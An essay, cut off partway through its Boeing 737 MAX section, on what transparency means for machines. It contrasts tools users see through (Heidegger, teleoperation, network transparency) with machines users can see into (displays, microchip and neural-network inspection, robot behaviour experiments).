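# Transparency as a metaphor for human-machine systems: what it means to see through a machine, and what it requires

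## From see-through materials to machines: the two readings of the metaphor

A material is transparent, in the literal sense, if it lets light through so that a person can see what lies on the other side. People also apply the word to machines, in two different senses. An engineer may describe a remote-controlled arm as transparent because the person guiding it hardly notices the machine and feels almost as though their own hand were doing the work. A regulator may ask for a transparent credit-scoring program and mean that someone should be able to find out how it reaches its decisions.

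The ambiguity matters most for automation, in which a machine, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. An autonomous machine goes further by choosing among actions to reach a goal in circumstances its designers did not individually specify, though the difference is one of degree. The operator is the person who uses, supervises or works alongside the machine. The interface is whatever carries information and commands between them, such as a screen, a lever, a warning tone or a typed conversation.

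### Seeing one thing through another

Window glass has a measurable property called transmittance, the fraction of light that a layer lets pass without changing the light's structure. In *Achromatic transparency*, the psychologist Walter Gerbino treats transmittance as only a first approximation to what a viewer experiences. The viewer sees two things along the same line of sight and can shift attention from the nearer to the farther. Physical transparency is neither sufficient nor necessary for this experience.

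A material can let light through without looking transparent. If a dark filter halves the light from a sheet of white paper with a luminance of 100 candelas per square metre, the covered part has a luminance of 50. A square of grey paper that reflects half as much light as the white also has a luminance of 50, so viewers cannot tell the two apart by their light. They see grey paper, which Scientific American's *Transparently Obvious* attributes to grey surfaces being far more common in nature than filters. Falkenberg and Faul (2021), in *The effect of scene articulation on transparent layer constancy*, similarly say that stained glass may look opaque against a uniform background. They mention this only in passing and their experiments did not test it, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

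*The Perception of Transparency* (Metelli, 1974) showed that even some mosaics of opaque colours look transparent. In one figure, a dark bar crosses a white cross, with an intermediate grey where they overlap. Every patch is flat and opaque, yet most people see a bar they can look through. Redrawing the figure so that the edges no longer continue straight where they cross weakens the impression, even though the greys are the same and touch the same neighbours.

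Brightness matters as well as shape. When real filters overlap, the fractions of light they pass multiply, so a 66% filter over a 50% filter lets through about 33%. In the magazine's demonstrations, crossed rectangles look transparent when the overlap is roughly as bright as real filters would make it, but not when it is much darker or lighter. Vision only partly follows optics. A red filter over a blue one should block nearly all the light and leave the overlap black, but the figure looks transparent when the overlap is a mid-dark grey. Singh and Anderson (2002) point out that Metelli himself noticed that a spinning black disc with sectors cut out of it looks more transparent than a white one that transmits the same amount of light, although his model predicted that they would look equally transparent.

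Kim and Kim (2026), in *Perceived Transparency from Dynamic Luminance Modulation in Uniform Center–Surround Displays*, used an even simpler scene. They showed 30 people a plain disc on a plain grey background while the disc gradually changed brightness, and asked whether its lightness or its transparency had changed. Participants chose transparency on 61% of trials when the disc was close to the background in brightness, against 37% when it stood out strongly. They chose it on 62% of trials when the disc's brightness was moving towards the background's and on 34% when it was moving away, although both directions covered the same range of greys. A second experiment with 30 new people gave the same pattern. Participants had only two answers to pick from and had just seen worked examples of each, so the percentages do not measure how often anybody would see a transparent disc unprompted. In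 earlier work that Kim and Kim describe, viewers of a similar still display did not mention transparency until the instructions introduced the idea.

So even seeing through a window requires a viewer and something distinguishable behind the glass. Measuring the glass alone will not settle whether anyone sees through it. In *Varieties of Transparency*, the philosophers Andrada, Clowes and Smart likewise treat the transparency of machines as a relation between a technology and a person or group, so the same device can be transparent to an expert and opaque to a newcomer.

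### Understanding as a kind of seeing

The word "transparent" describes materials such as glass, but people also apply it to machines such as credit-scoring programs. *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980) gives a general account of such transfers. It describes a metaphor as a partial mapping of the structure of one concept onto another, usually from something concrete and familiar onto something abstract. These mappings shape thought as well as language. When people think of an argument as a war, they treat the speakers as adversaries and their points as attacks and defences, and so they talk of losing ground or shooting an opponent down.

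The mapping relevant to transparency is often called "knowing is seeing". Lakoff and Johnson's article lists it as "Understanding Is Seeing", with examples such as "I see what you're saying" and "Now I've got the whole picture". *Ideas Are Perceptions*, a collection of English phrases, adds "shed more light on this issue" and "I was in the dark for a long time", in which light stands for information. From such phrases it is a small step to calling a clear explanation transparent and a baffling one opaque. Gerbino also traces the metaphor to the sensory experience of transparency, and notes that it appears in fields as different as linguistics and politics.

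Lakoff and Johnson also argue that metaphors bring entailments with them. If time is money, then time is a limited resource and people can waste it. The metaphor of sight has an often misleading entailment. Because seeing is quick and mostly effortless once nothing blocks the view, the metaphor suggests that removing the obstruction is enough to deliver understanding. But a radiologist can see a fracture in a perfectly clear X-ray film where most other people see a grey blur. Lakoff and Johnson hold that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights", and this one hides the skill and effort that go into making sense of what one sees.

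When the metaphor is applied to a machine, the machine can correspond to either the pane or the thing behind it. That choice determines what the other parts of the scene represent.

| Literal case | The machine is the pane | The machine is the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The user's actions going out and their results coming back | Information about what the machine is doing and why |
| Pane | The machine itself | A display, log, explanation or open casing |
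| Viewer | A user busy with a task | An operator, or anyone else who inspects the machine |
| Scene | The task, such as a text, a road or a distant object | The machine's goals, workings, performance and limits |

A person who wants to look into a modern machine nearly always looks at a display or reads an explanation, and either can mislead in a way that clean glass does not. It therefore matters how faithful the display or explanation is, meaning how closely it matches the process that actually produced the machine's behaviour. Reading the display also takes practice. Andrada and colleagues use the philosopher Richard Heersmink's term "representational transparency" for how easily a user can interpret what an informational device presents, and they class it with the transparency of tools that skilled users stop noticing. On that view, a user has to be able to see through the display in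 this sense before they can use it to see into the machine.

### The machine as pane, the machine as scene

Seeing-through transparency means that the user stops noticing the machine and works on the task as if directly. Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use and give the everyday example of word processing. A practised writer thinks about the sentence and barely notices the keyboard and menus. If the program is unfamiliar or slow, the writer's attention shifts back to it and the sentence suffers. The idea has a long history in the philosophy of tools, beginning with the example of the hammer.

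Seeing-into transparency means that a person can inspect the machine's goals, workings, performance and limits. Andrada and colleagues call this reflective transparency. A driver has some of it if she can find out that her navigation app chose an odd route to avoid a closed bridge. Their category also includes the energy and labour that go into building a system, and the effects of using it on the user's own abilities, such as what years of satellite navigation do to a person's sense of direction. Researchers in human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with equipment, ask for transparency more closely tied to the task. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report on nuclear power plants, describes the principle as making automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance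 and effects visible to the operator.

Different fields use different readings, which helps to explain why the confusion lasts. Skraaning and colleagues observe that human factors uses "transparent" in the seeing-into sense, while teleoperation, computer network design and mobile communications use it for technology so well made that it seems invisible. A network engineer and a safety specialist could both sign a document that requires transparent automation, and the engineer might then hide the automation's workings while the specialist displays them.

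The word's meaning has also shifted within computing, as the sociologist Sherry Turkle described in The American Prospect in 1997. Around 1980, she wrote, most computer users who spoke of transparency meant being able to "open the hood" and poke around. Macintosh users meant almost the reverse, that documents and programs appeared as easily interpreted icons and they could get things done without going below the surface of the screen. Turkle thought the Macintosh sense had won, in ordinary speech as well as among computer people. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Mask of the Machine*, a summary of her article, connects the shift with schooling: educators had once expected computer-literate students to learn, at least in principle, how the machine worked inside, but by the 1990s students were learning to use it as an appliance. Public demands for transparent AI have since revived the older sense.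 The European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven key requirements in its 2019 guidelines, but Andrada and colleagues complain that it did not define the term any further.

The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whom Andrada and colleagues quote, argues that the two properties can vary independently, so more of one need not mean less of the other. A user may understand exactly how a device works but still notice it because it is broken. Another device may work so smoothly that its user forgets it, even though its inner workings are impenetrable. Andrada and colleagues give Facebook's Edgerank, the algorithm that selected the posts in a user's feed, as an example of the second case. People dealt with their friends' news as though nothing stood in between, and could find out or change very little about how the selection worked. Some industrial decision-support systems are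 probably the reverse, awkward to use but open to inspection.

The remaining combination, a machine that is highly transparent in both senses, is harder to achieve. Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can offer a great deal of both at once, because looking into a machine takes attention away from the task. A driver who is thinking about the route-finding algorithm is not thinking about the road. Offering the two kinds of transparency at different times avoids much of this conflict. A navigation app can stay unobtrusive during the drive and show its settings and the reasons for its routes while the driver is planning the trip at home. The conflict remains when an operator needs to know what the machine is doing in the middle of a task and has no time to stop and inspect it.

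### Boxes, mental models and situation awareness

Engineers use a related metaphor of boxes. A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, while a glass box is one whose inner workings they can inspect. In research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems intelligible to people, a glass-box model is typically one that its designers made simple enough to interpret directly. A deep neural network counts as a black box that needs a separate explanation after the fact. Skraaning and colleagues add a translucent box between the two, for automation that gives operators a simplified rationale but hides most of its workings.

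They also pair the glass box with seeing-into and the black box with seeing-through. The first pairing works well, but the second is looser because a closed machine can still be obtrusive. A program that keeps interrupting its user to request approval for recommendations it never explains is a black box, yet the user can't overlook it. Skraaning and colleagues partly concede this when they point out that the opacity of complex AI models is usually a by-product of the technology, whereas designers may aim for seeing-through transparency.

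When a machine's inner workings are made visible, how an operator interprets them depends on a mental model, the working idea of the machine that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. A mental model can feel obvious and still be wrong. For example, someone who turns a thermostat up to its maximum to warm a cold room faster is treating the dial like a tap that controls the flow of heat. In a simple heating system, the boiler runs at the same rate whatever the setting, and the dial only sets the temperature at which it stops. The person can see the numbers on the dial, but seeing them does not correct the mistake.

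Research on transparent machines also relies on the idea of situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the best-known account of it in 1995, dividing it into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a control room operator who notices that the water level in a tank is falling has reached the first level. Realising that the cause is a stuck valve rather than a planned drain is the second. The third is working out that the pump will run dry in about ten minutes, which tells the operator how long there is to act.

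A person who wants to see into an autonomous machine needs much the same things: access to information about the machine, an understanding of that information, and a projection of what the machine will do. The SAT model of 2014, a US military research framework for deciding what such a machine should show, adopts Endsley's levels almost directly. The fit isn't perfect, because her levels describe a person's grasp of the whole situation, and the machine is only one part of that. A ship's autopilot could correctly report its heading, goal and next turn, and the officer on watch could still miss a fishing boat crossing ahead.

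## Physical visibility: what looking at a machine does and does not show

A machine is physically visible if a person can see its parts or movements. The maker of a skeleton clock cuts away most of the metal plates and puts the works under a glass dome so that anyone can watch the wheels turn.

A patient viewer can learn how clockwork runs by looking at it. A spring turns a large wheel, whose teeth push the teeth of a smaller one, and so on to the escapement, a rocking catch that lets the last wheel advance one tooth at a time. Each part acts on the next by touching it, so the viewer can follow the chain of causes from the spring to the hands. The shapes of the parts also limit what they can do. For example, a wheel with 60 teeth has to turn a wheel with 10 teeth six times for each turn of its own. The parts are few enough, and move slowly enough, for a person to keep track of them.

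A bicycle is simpler still, and its working parts are in plain view, yet many people who have seen thousands of bicycles do not know how one fits together. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, gave 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, an unfinished sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. In 44% of cases they made at least one mistake that would have badly impaired the bicycle, most often by running the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. When they only had to pick the right picture out of four, 40% still made a mistake. In a further test, people made fewer errors with a real bicycle in front of them, but they still made some.

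Visible parts may even make people overconfident. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes experiments by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood devices such as zips and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts or film plots. Rozenblit and Keil suspected that people mistake seeing a mechanism for understanding it.

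### A microchip under glass

If the clockmaker put a microprocessor under the same dome, a viewer would see a small patterned rectangle with nothing moving on it. An early home-computer chip contains several thousand transistors, tiny switches that a voltage turns on or off, and runs through about a million cycles a second. A microscope would make the transistors visible, and a slowed-down simulation would make their switching slow enough to follow. But the transistors look much alike, and what each one does depends on its connections. What the chip is doing also depends on the program in memory, and the chip looks the same whether it is running a game or a payroll.

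In 1990, Boston's Computer Museum opened the Walk-Through Computer, an enlarged computer that Turkle described in The American Prospect. It had a room-sized keyboard and windows into blown-up components. Visitors could follow a command to a route-finding program through the layers of software and hardware to the patterns of electrons on a chip. The museum's own studies found that many people went through without grasping the idea of layers. One schoolteacher contrasted the exhibit with a microscope, which shows more structure in a cell as the magnification goes up, while the enlarged computer gave the children a keyboard "big enough to sit on".

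### Every transistor in view

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had a far more complete view of the machine they studied, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project, Visual6502, had removed the packaging from several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through light microscopes and worked out from the pictures how 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator built from that wiring diagram gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

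Jonas and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied neuroscientists' methods for studying brains to the recordings. Engineers already know how the 6502 works, so they could check the results against what a student of computer architecture learns. Such a student learns that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends signals that make other units carry it out, such as the registers that hold numbers and the circuit that adds them. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

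One method borrowed from brain research is to destroy a part of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. The loss of any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and the loss of any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, but 186 transistors each stopped exactly one game. These 186 do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, and nothing about them is specific to a game, so it would be naive to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors.

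Recordings of single transistors were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness. In a brain, this might suggest that a cell helps process brightness, but none of the paper's five examples had any direct connection with it. Pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, but assuming independence gave very poor predictions of how larger groups switched together. Adding up the activity in patches of the chip produced rhythms rather like those of a real brain, though in the chip they are only side effects of the computation.

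Other methods did find real features of the chip. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into groups, including some that store data and others that mostly invert signals. Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region improves predictions about another, correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A technique that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few patterns identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Someone who knew all of this still could not say how the chip adds two numbers.

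People can clearly understand a 6502, so it was the methods that failed, but they were tested under rather narrow conditions. Jonas and Kording ran the standard analyses themselves, as a check on what they call "naïve use". Neuroscientists who did not know what the chip was and could follow up their own hunches might have done better, but no such group was given the chip. The simulator was also too slow to play a game for long, so the recordings covered little more than the chip starting up. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They add that a researcher who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

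They are also cautious about applying the result to brains, which differ from processors in many ways, though they see little reason to expect the same tools to work better there. For machines, I think the experiment shows that a complete and accurate view of the parts can fail to explain how the whole works. That view was still useful, because the simulator used in the experiment could not have been built without the wiring diagram. Engineers also have a description that groups the transistors into units and gives the job of each unit.

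### Weights that anyone can read

Some AI developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers set during training that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them can inspect every number in the network, while no one can inspect a living brain that completely.

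A very small network illustrates what looking at a machine does not show. Suppose two switches control a light on a staircase, and each sends 1 when up and 0 when down. Unit A adds the two inputs and turns on if the total is more than 0.5. Unit B does the same, but with a threshold of 1.5. The output unit subtracts B from A and turns the light on if the result is more than 0.5. The whole network consists of nine numbers: six weights (five are 1 and one is −1) and three thresholds.

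Working through the cases shows that A turns on when at least one switch is up and B turns on when both are, so the light comes on when exactly one switch is up. None of the nine numbers is labelled "exactly one". The size of the numbers is also a poor guide to what the machine does. Multiplying all nine by ten does not affect the light, but raising B's threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 prevents B from ever turning on, so the light stays on when both switches are up.

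A person can work through nine numbers in a few minutes. A language model with seven billion weights is small by current standards, but reading them all at one a second, without a break, would take about 220 years. The reader would then still have to work out what the units do together.

Jonas and Kording drew the parallel themselves in 2017, writing that researchers had made progress on networks that classify images, while more complex systems remained "completely opaque". Researchers have since learned to trace parts of the computation inside language models, but they had to develop special methods because they could not read the computation directly from the weights.

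A trained network is harder to explain than the 6502 in one respect. A small team designed the chip, so its modules have names and purposes that an investigator can hope to rediscover. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its performance, without giving its parts names or intended purposes. The network is easier to explain in another respect, because a researcher can choose its task, feed it any input and switch off any unit while it works, which is control that Jonas and Kording lacked. Publishing the weights lets people outside the company that built the model run those experiments and test the model's behaviour at length without the company's permission.

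### Watching what a machine does

A person might learn more about a machine by watching what it does than by looking at its parts. This often works with people and animals, whose aims we are used to guessing from their movements. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested this idea in *Improving Robot Transparency* with R5, a small robot on tracks that roams around looking for people.

A fixed plan of six "drives" controls R5's behavior, each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. Roam keeps the robot moving, but if the infrared sensors detect a nearby obstacle, Emergency Avoid takes over and backs the robot away. Sleep becomes more urgent as time passes and eventually shuts the robot down for a while to save its battery. It does this only near an obstacle, where people are less likely to trip over the robot. The other three drives scan ahead, protect the motors and check whether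 a heat source is a person.

An onlooker sees only what a robot does, and the same behaviour can have several causes. A stationary R5 robot may be scanning the space ahead, waiting for help with a jammed motor, or saving its battery. Wortham and colleagues therefore gave some onlookers a live display that showed the robot's drives as labelled boxes, each of which lit up when its drive became active.

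In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot in a pen with a researcher, either with or without the display. In a second experiment, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. The researchers switched a large monitor beside the pen on for some periods and off for others. Participants then described in their own words what the robot was trying to do, why its lights flashed and what the person in the pen was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group each answer came from, compared the answers with the robot's actual drives and scored each one 0, 1 or 2.

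| | Video, robot only | Video with display | Live, robot only | Live with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mean accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display raised the accuracy score by more than one and a half points in both experiments, and chance would rarely produce gaps that large (p = 0.0065 for the video and p = 0.0013 for the live robot). The maximum score for the video was 6 because Wortham and colleagues left out a question about why the robot stopped every so often, which people had understood in different ways. They reworded the question and counted it at the science centre, which should have raised the maximum there to 8, but the paper still gives the scale as 0 to 6.

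Of the people who saw the plain video, 68% said they understood what the robot was trying to do, yet the group averaged fewer than two points. One participant with a science or engineering degree thought that R5 was making a three-dimensional map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was looking for certain colours. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people without an accurate model build a plausible story from the surroundings and what they already know about robots. Many people who saw the display still had a poor idea of what the robot was doing. Only one person in the video group with the display worked out that the robot was sleeping, although the Sleep box lit up each time.

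The experiments do not show why the display helped. It showed people phrases such as "Detect Human", and the marker then scored their answers against the same list of drives. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reading the labels. A printed list beside the pen might have had part of the same effect, but Wortham and colleagues did not test one. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers later had a robot speak its choices aloud and found a comparable improvement, which does not settle how much the labels alone contributed. The science-centre groups also came at different times and differed in average age (48 without the display and 40 with it). Neither experiment with the display asked people to predict the robot's next move.

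Still, people who only watched did badly in both experiments. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* that even designers have trouble working out what their own robots are doing by observation alone. A designer who knows the whole plan still can't always tell which part of it is running.

### From open machines to usable ones

Early computer enthusiasts called a machine transparent when they could understand how it worked, even if they couldn't see it working. In her 1995 book *Life on the Screen*, Turkle contrasts "my transparent Apple II" with the later Macintosh. A person who lifted the Apple II's lid saw a board full of black plastic packages, and the machine ran on the 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain. It was transparent because a determined user could learn the rules by which a typed command became operations inside it. Turkle recalls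 in The American Prospect that when she took a programming course at Harvard in 1978, the professor introduced the computer as a giant calculator whose workings students could always unpack mechanically.

The Macintosh of 1984 put a picture of a desktop between the user and the machine's workings, and "transparent" took on a newer sense, easy to operate. Turkle (2004), in *How Computers Change the Way We Think*, points out that this kind of transparency, oddly, depended on the screen hiding those workings. She concludes that the word had come to mean "epistemic opacity", or not knowing how the machine works.

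People use the question "How does this work?" to ask either how to use a machine or how its mechanism operates, so they can mistake knowing one for knowing the other. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone who asks this question while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. That person wants instructions, and an account of short-range radio would not help.

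The Boston museum made the same change. When it updated the Walk-Through Computer in 1995, its director wanted to show more clearly how a keystroke becomes a signal inside the machine. His younger staff preferred to explain what a disk drive or a CD-ROM player is for, and they prevailed. The new version kept the giant keyboard but dropped the idea of an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, which the original was meant to make visible.

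Turkle sees a broad cultural change here, from looking for mechanisms to being content with surfaces. Her evidence comes from conversations and observation, so it doesn't measure how common each sense of the word was. Michael L. Black's *Usable and Useful* (2020) looks for the origins of the change in the computer industry, tracing the habit of hiding technical detail to models of usability that IBM and Apple proposed when the public worried that personal computers were too hard to use. The two accounts are compatible, since companies could have hidden the workings for commercial reasons and so changed what their customers expected to know.

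Turkle acknowledges that some thinkers find the new opacity empowering because it lets anyone use sophisticated tools. She saw some of the appeal while playing SimLife, a game about running an ecosystem, with a 13-year-old called Tim. A message warned him that his "orgot" was being eaten. Tim didn't know what an orgot was, and told her he didn't need to know to play. Not knowing does little harm in a game, but a physicist at MIT described a more serious case to her. Students were buying simulations too complex for them to build themselves, and if the assumptions behind one were wrong, they would not know where to look for the mistake.

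## Seeing through: machines that drop out of the user's attention

Hiding a machine's workings harms students who rely on simulations they cannot check. But designers have a good reason to do it, because people usually do better when they can think about the task and forget the tool. Philosophers described this experience long before computer screens existed. Engineers who build remote-controlled arms and computer networks have their own versions of the idea, and Boeing relied on one in the 737 MAX, with disastrous results.

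### Hammers, spectacles and canes

Discussions of this kind of transparency usually start with a passage about hammering in *Being and Time* (1927), by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger worked in phenomenology, which describes experience from the point of view of the person who has it. He argued that people first meet the things around them as equipment, meaning things to do something with. They take in a room as a place to live in before they think of it as a space between four walls. In the same way, a carpenter nailing down a board meets the hammer as something to drive nails with, and knows it better as a hammer the more he uses it and the less he stares at it. Heidegger calls this way of being available for use "readiness-to-hand".

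Heidegger insists that use has "its own kind of sight", which guides the carpenter's hand, and that no amount of looking at the outside of a thing can replace it. Wheeler (2019), in *The reappearing tool*, identifies this with seeing-through transparency and adds that the user stops noticing both the tool and the contact with it.

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), the philosopher Don Ihde writes an embodiment relation as (I–technology) → world, with the device on the user's side of the arrow. Someone wearing spectacles, for example, looks through the lenses at the street and soon forgets them. He writes a hermeneutic relation as I → (technology–world), with the device on the world's side, and here the user reads the device. Someone indoors who looks at a thermometer on the outside wall learns that it is cold without feeling cold. Ihde didn't think embodiment was ever complete, since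 spectacles press on the nose and their rims cut into the view. He also saw a contradiction in wanting complete embodiment, because people want a device to change what they can do but also want not to notice it.

Wheeler takes a further example from Maurice Merleau-Ponty, another phenomenologist. A blind woman who is used to her cane notices the kerb without paying attention to the cane. The cane functions as a sense organ for her, and she doesn't experience it as an object, just as other people don't experience their ears as objects.

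This has some experimental support. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues, whose work Wheeler describes, fitted people blind from birth with a camera that drove an array of vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a little practice, the wearers who controlled the camera themselves could judge how many objects were in front of them, where they were and which was larger, and could reach out and pick things up. They normally stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could deliberately bring the feeling back, but they then stopped perceiving the objects.

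A device can go unnoticed without anyone perceiving anything through it. North Sense, a small device attached to the chest by piercings, vibrates gently when it faces magnetic north. Wheeler cites a member of the company behind it, who said that after several weeks he sometimes failed to feel the vibrations. This is weak evidence that he perceived north through the device, because it comes from the people selling it and because anyone stops noticing a steady touch, such as a ring or a watch strap. The camera wearers are better evidence because they could act on vibrations they no longer felt.

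### Skill, and two things a user has to learn

A cane is not transparent to its user on the first day. Andrada and colleagues say that attention passes through a device to the task only when the user has some mastery of it, and they cite studies in which practice with a tool changed how the brain represents the space around the body. In the best-known of these, Atsushi Iriki and his colleagues recorded the activity of brain cells in macaques that had learned to pull in food with a rake. After a macaque had used the rake, some cells that responded to things seen near its hand also began to respond to things near the rake. This did not happen when the animal merely held it. These results fit Heidegger's emphasis on use, though recordings from monkeys can't show what a carpenter is aware of.

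Using a device that carries information takes two separate skills, which *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2015) treats as two kinds of transparency. One of these, procedural transparency, is how effortlessly, and with how little conscious attention, a person operates the device. The paper's example is Otto, an imaginary man with a failing memory who keeps addresses in a notebook. On his way to a museum, Otto opens the notebook without first thinking that the address is in it and then deciding to look.

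Representational transparency, or ease of interpretation, varies with what the user knows. Most people can see at once how a weathervane relates to the wind. Interpreting a voltmeter takes a little more knowledge, and the pattern of bands that a molecular biologist uses to compare proteins is nearly opaque to everyone else.

A person can have one of these two skills without the other. A child can easily flick through brain scans on a tablet with no idea what they show. A radiologist in her first week with a new hospital system might understand every scan but not know how to find the next one.

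### What breakdown reveals

Equipment comes back into view when something goes wrong. Heidegger says that people discover a tool is unusable by trying to use it, and that it becomes "conspicuous" only then. The English translators of *Being and Time* explain in a note that he had three similar situations in mind. A hammer with a loose head is conspicuous. If the nails are missing, the hammer and the boards become "obtrusive", because they lie there until somebody finds nails. A stack of timber in front of the workbench is "obstinate" because the carpenter has to move it before he can start, even though nothing is wrong with it. Heidegger adds that the disturbance brings the whole workshop into view, along with what the work was for.

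These intrusions vary in strength. In *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, Wheeler describes a driver who adjusts to a slightly weak clutch almost without thinking and stays mostly occupied with the road. Wheeler compares this driver with a mechanic who needs explicit knowledge of how engines work to trace a recurring fault.

Noticing a machine and understanding it are independent, which Wheeler calls a "double dissociation". A person may drive an automatic car for thirty years without noticing the gearbox or knowing what is inside it. When the gearbox starts to slip, the driver notices it, and so no longer sees through it, but is no better able to say what is wrong. Heidegger's workshop example makes breakdown look more instructive than it usually is, because a carpenter can see what is wrong with a loose hammer head by glancing at it.

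### Matching what the hand feels

In teleoperation, a person moves a handle and a machine elsewhere copies the movement, perhaps inside a patient's body or behind the wall of a radioactive cell. In many systems, motors in the handle push back so that the operator feels what the tool is touching. In *Stability and Transparency in Bilateral Teleoperation* (1993), Dale Lawrence gave an exact condition for such a system to be transparent.

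The condition uses the idea of impedance, which is the force it takes to move something divided by the velocity at which it moves. A spoon in honey has a higher impedance than a spoon in water. With springs and heavy objects the value also depends on how rapidly the hand moves back and forth. Lawrence's condition is

Z_t = Z_e

where Z_t is the impedance that the system transmits to the operator's hand and Z_e is the impedance of the environment, the thing the tool is touching. If the two are equal for every movement, pushing the handle feels exactly like pushing the object.

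Suppose the tool presses on a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. Compressing it by one centimetre takes 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. If the operator rocks the tool back and forth once a second, the spring's impedance is about 159 newton-seconds per metre (the stiffness divided by 2π). A transparent system would transmit the same impedance, so an operator who pushed the handle in by one centimetre would feel 10 newtons.

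Real machines change the force the operator feels. If the connection between handle and tool is as flexible as the spring, moving the handle one centimetre compresses the spring by only half a centimetre. The operator feels 5 newtons instead of 10, so the object seems half as stiff as it is. The handle's mass also causes an error, which grows with the speed of the movement. If the handle weighs half a kilogram and the operator moves it one centimetre to either side once a second, the force at the end of each stroke is about 9.8 newtons, which is close enough to 10. At five strokes a second, about half the spring's force goes into reversing the handle's motion, and only about 5 newtons reach the hand.

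Lawrence compared ways of linking handle and tool and found that a system must send both force and velocity in both directions to transmit impedance accurately. He also showed that transparency conflicts with stability, the system's ability to settle down and not start shaking by itself. The conflict is easy to see when there is a delay between handle and tool.

Suppose the signals take a tenth of a second for the round trip, and the operator pushes the handle in three centimetres at ten centimetres a second, then draws it back at the same speed. With a real spring, the hand would put in 0.45 joules of energy and get the same amount back. With the delay, the force lags the handle's movement by a centimetre of travel. It is too weak on the way in, so the hand puts in only 0.20 joules, and too strong on the way out, so the handle gives back 0.65 joules. The motors supply the extra 0.45 joules,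 and they add more with each stroke, so the arm may start to bounce against the object.

Engineers can prevent this by adding drag to the handle. Absorbing the 0.45-joule surplus in this example would require 7.5 newtons of drag at the speed of the stroke, acting over six centimetres of travel. But the operator would feel the same resistance when moving the tool at that speed through empty air, where Z_e is practically zero. A stiffer object or a longer delay would require more drag.

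Lawrence's condition describes only the machine, much as transmittance describes a pane of glass. Meeting it ensures that what the operator feels through the machine is faithful, but not that she will forget the machine. A novice may find even a perfectly matched arm distracting. People can also forget a tool that doesn't meet the condition, as a carpenter forgets his hammer even though its weight and springiness change everything his hand feels. An operator who has stopped thinking about a well-matched arm can still rely on touch to distinguish bone from soft tissue. With a badly matched arm, she might be just as absorbed in the task and press too hard.

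### Changes that users never notice

Programmers call a change "transparent" when nobody outside the system will notice it. Replacing a company's database with a faster one is transparent if every program that uses the database can still send the same requests and get the same kinds of answer. Andrada and colleagues quote the philosophers Turilli and Floridi, who observe that computer scientists are more likely to use the word to mean "a condition of information invisibility" than to mean openness.

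A familiar example is a network drive. The files may be on a computer in another building, but they appear in an ordinary folder and the user opens them like any other file. With older file transfer methods, the user had to start a separate program, connect to the other computer and copy the file across. Designers of distributed systems, in which many computers work together as one, list several such transparencies. Location transparency means that users need not know where something is, and failure transparency means that they don't notice when one computer breaks and another takes over.

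Software can't completely hide the distance to another computer, because signals take time to travel. Failures that the system can't cover up are a worse problem. If the distant computer loses power, the user sees that the word processor has stopped responding, but nothing on the screen shows why. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport joked in 1987 that in a distributed system, a computer you didn't know existed can break and make your own unusable.

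### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to be what programmers call a transparent change, with new parts inside and the same interface for the pilots. The company needed a competitor for the Airbus A320neo. Skraaning and colleagues explain that a new airframe and retraining for the many pilots who already flew the 737 would both have been extremely expensive. But the larger, more efficient engines did not fit under the old wing, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle, the new engine housings produced lift, which tended to raise the nose further and made the control column feel lighter than in earlier models.

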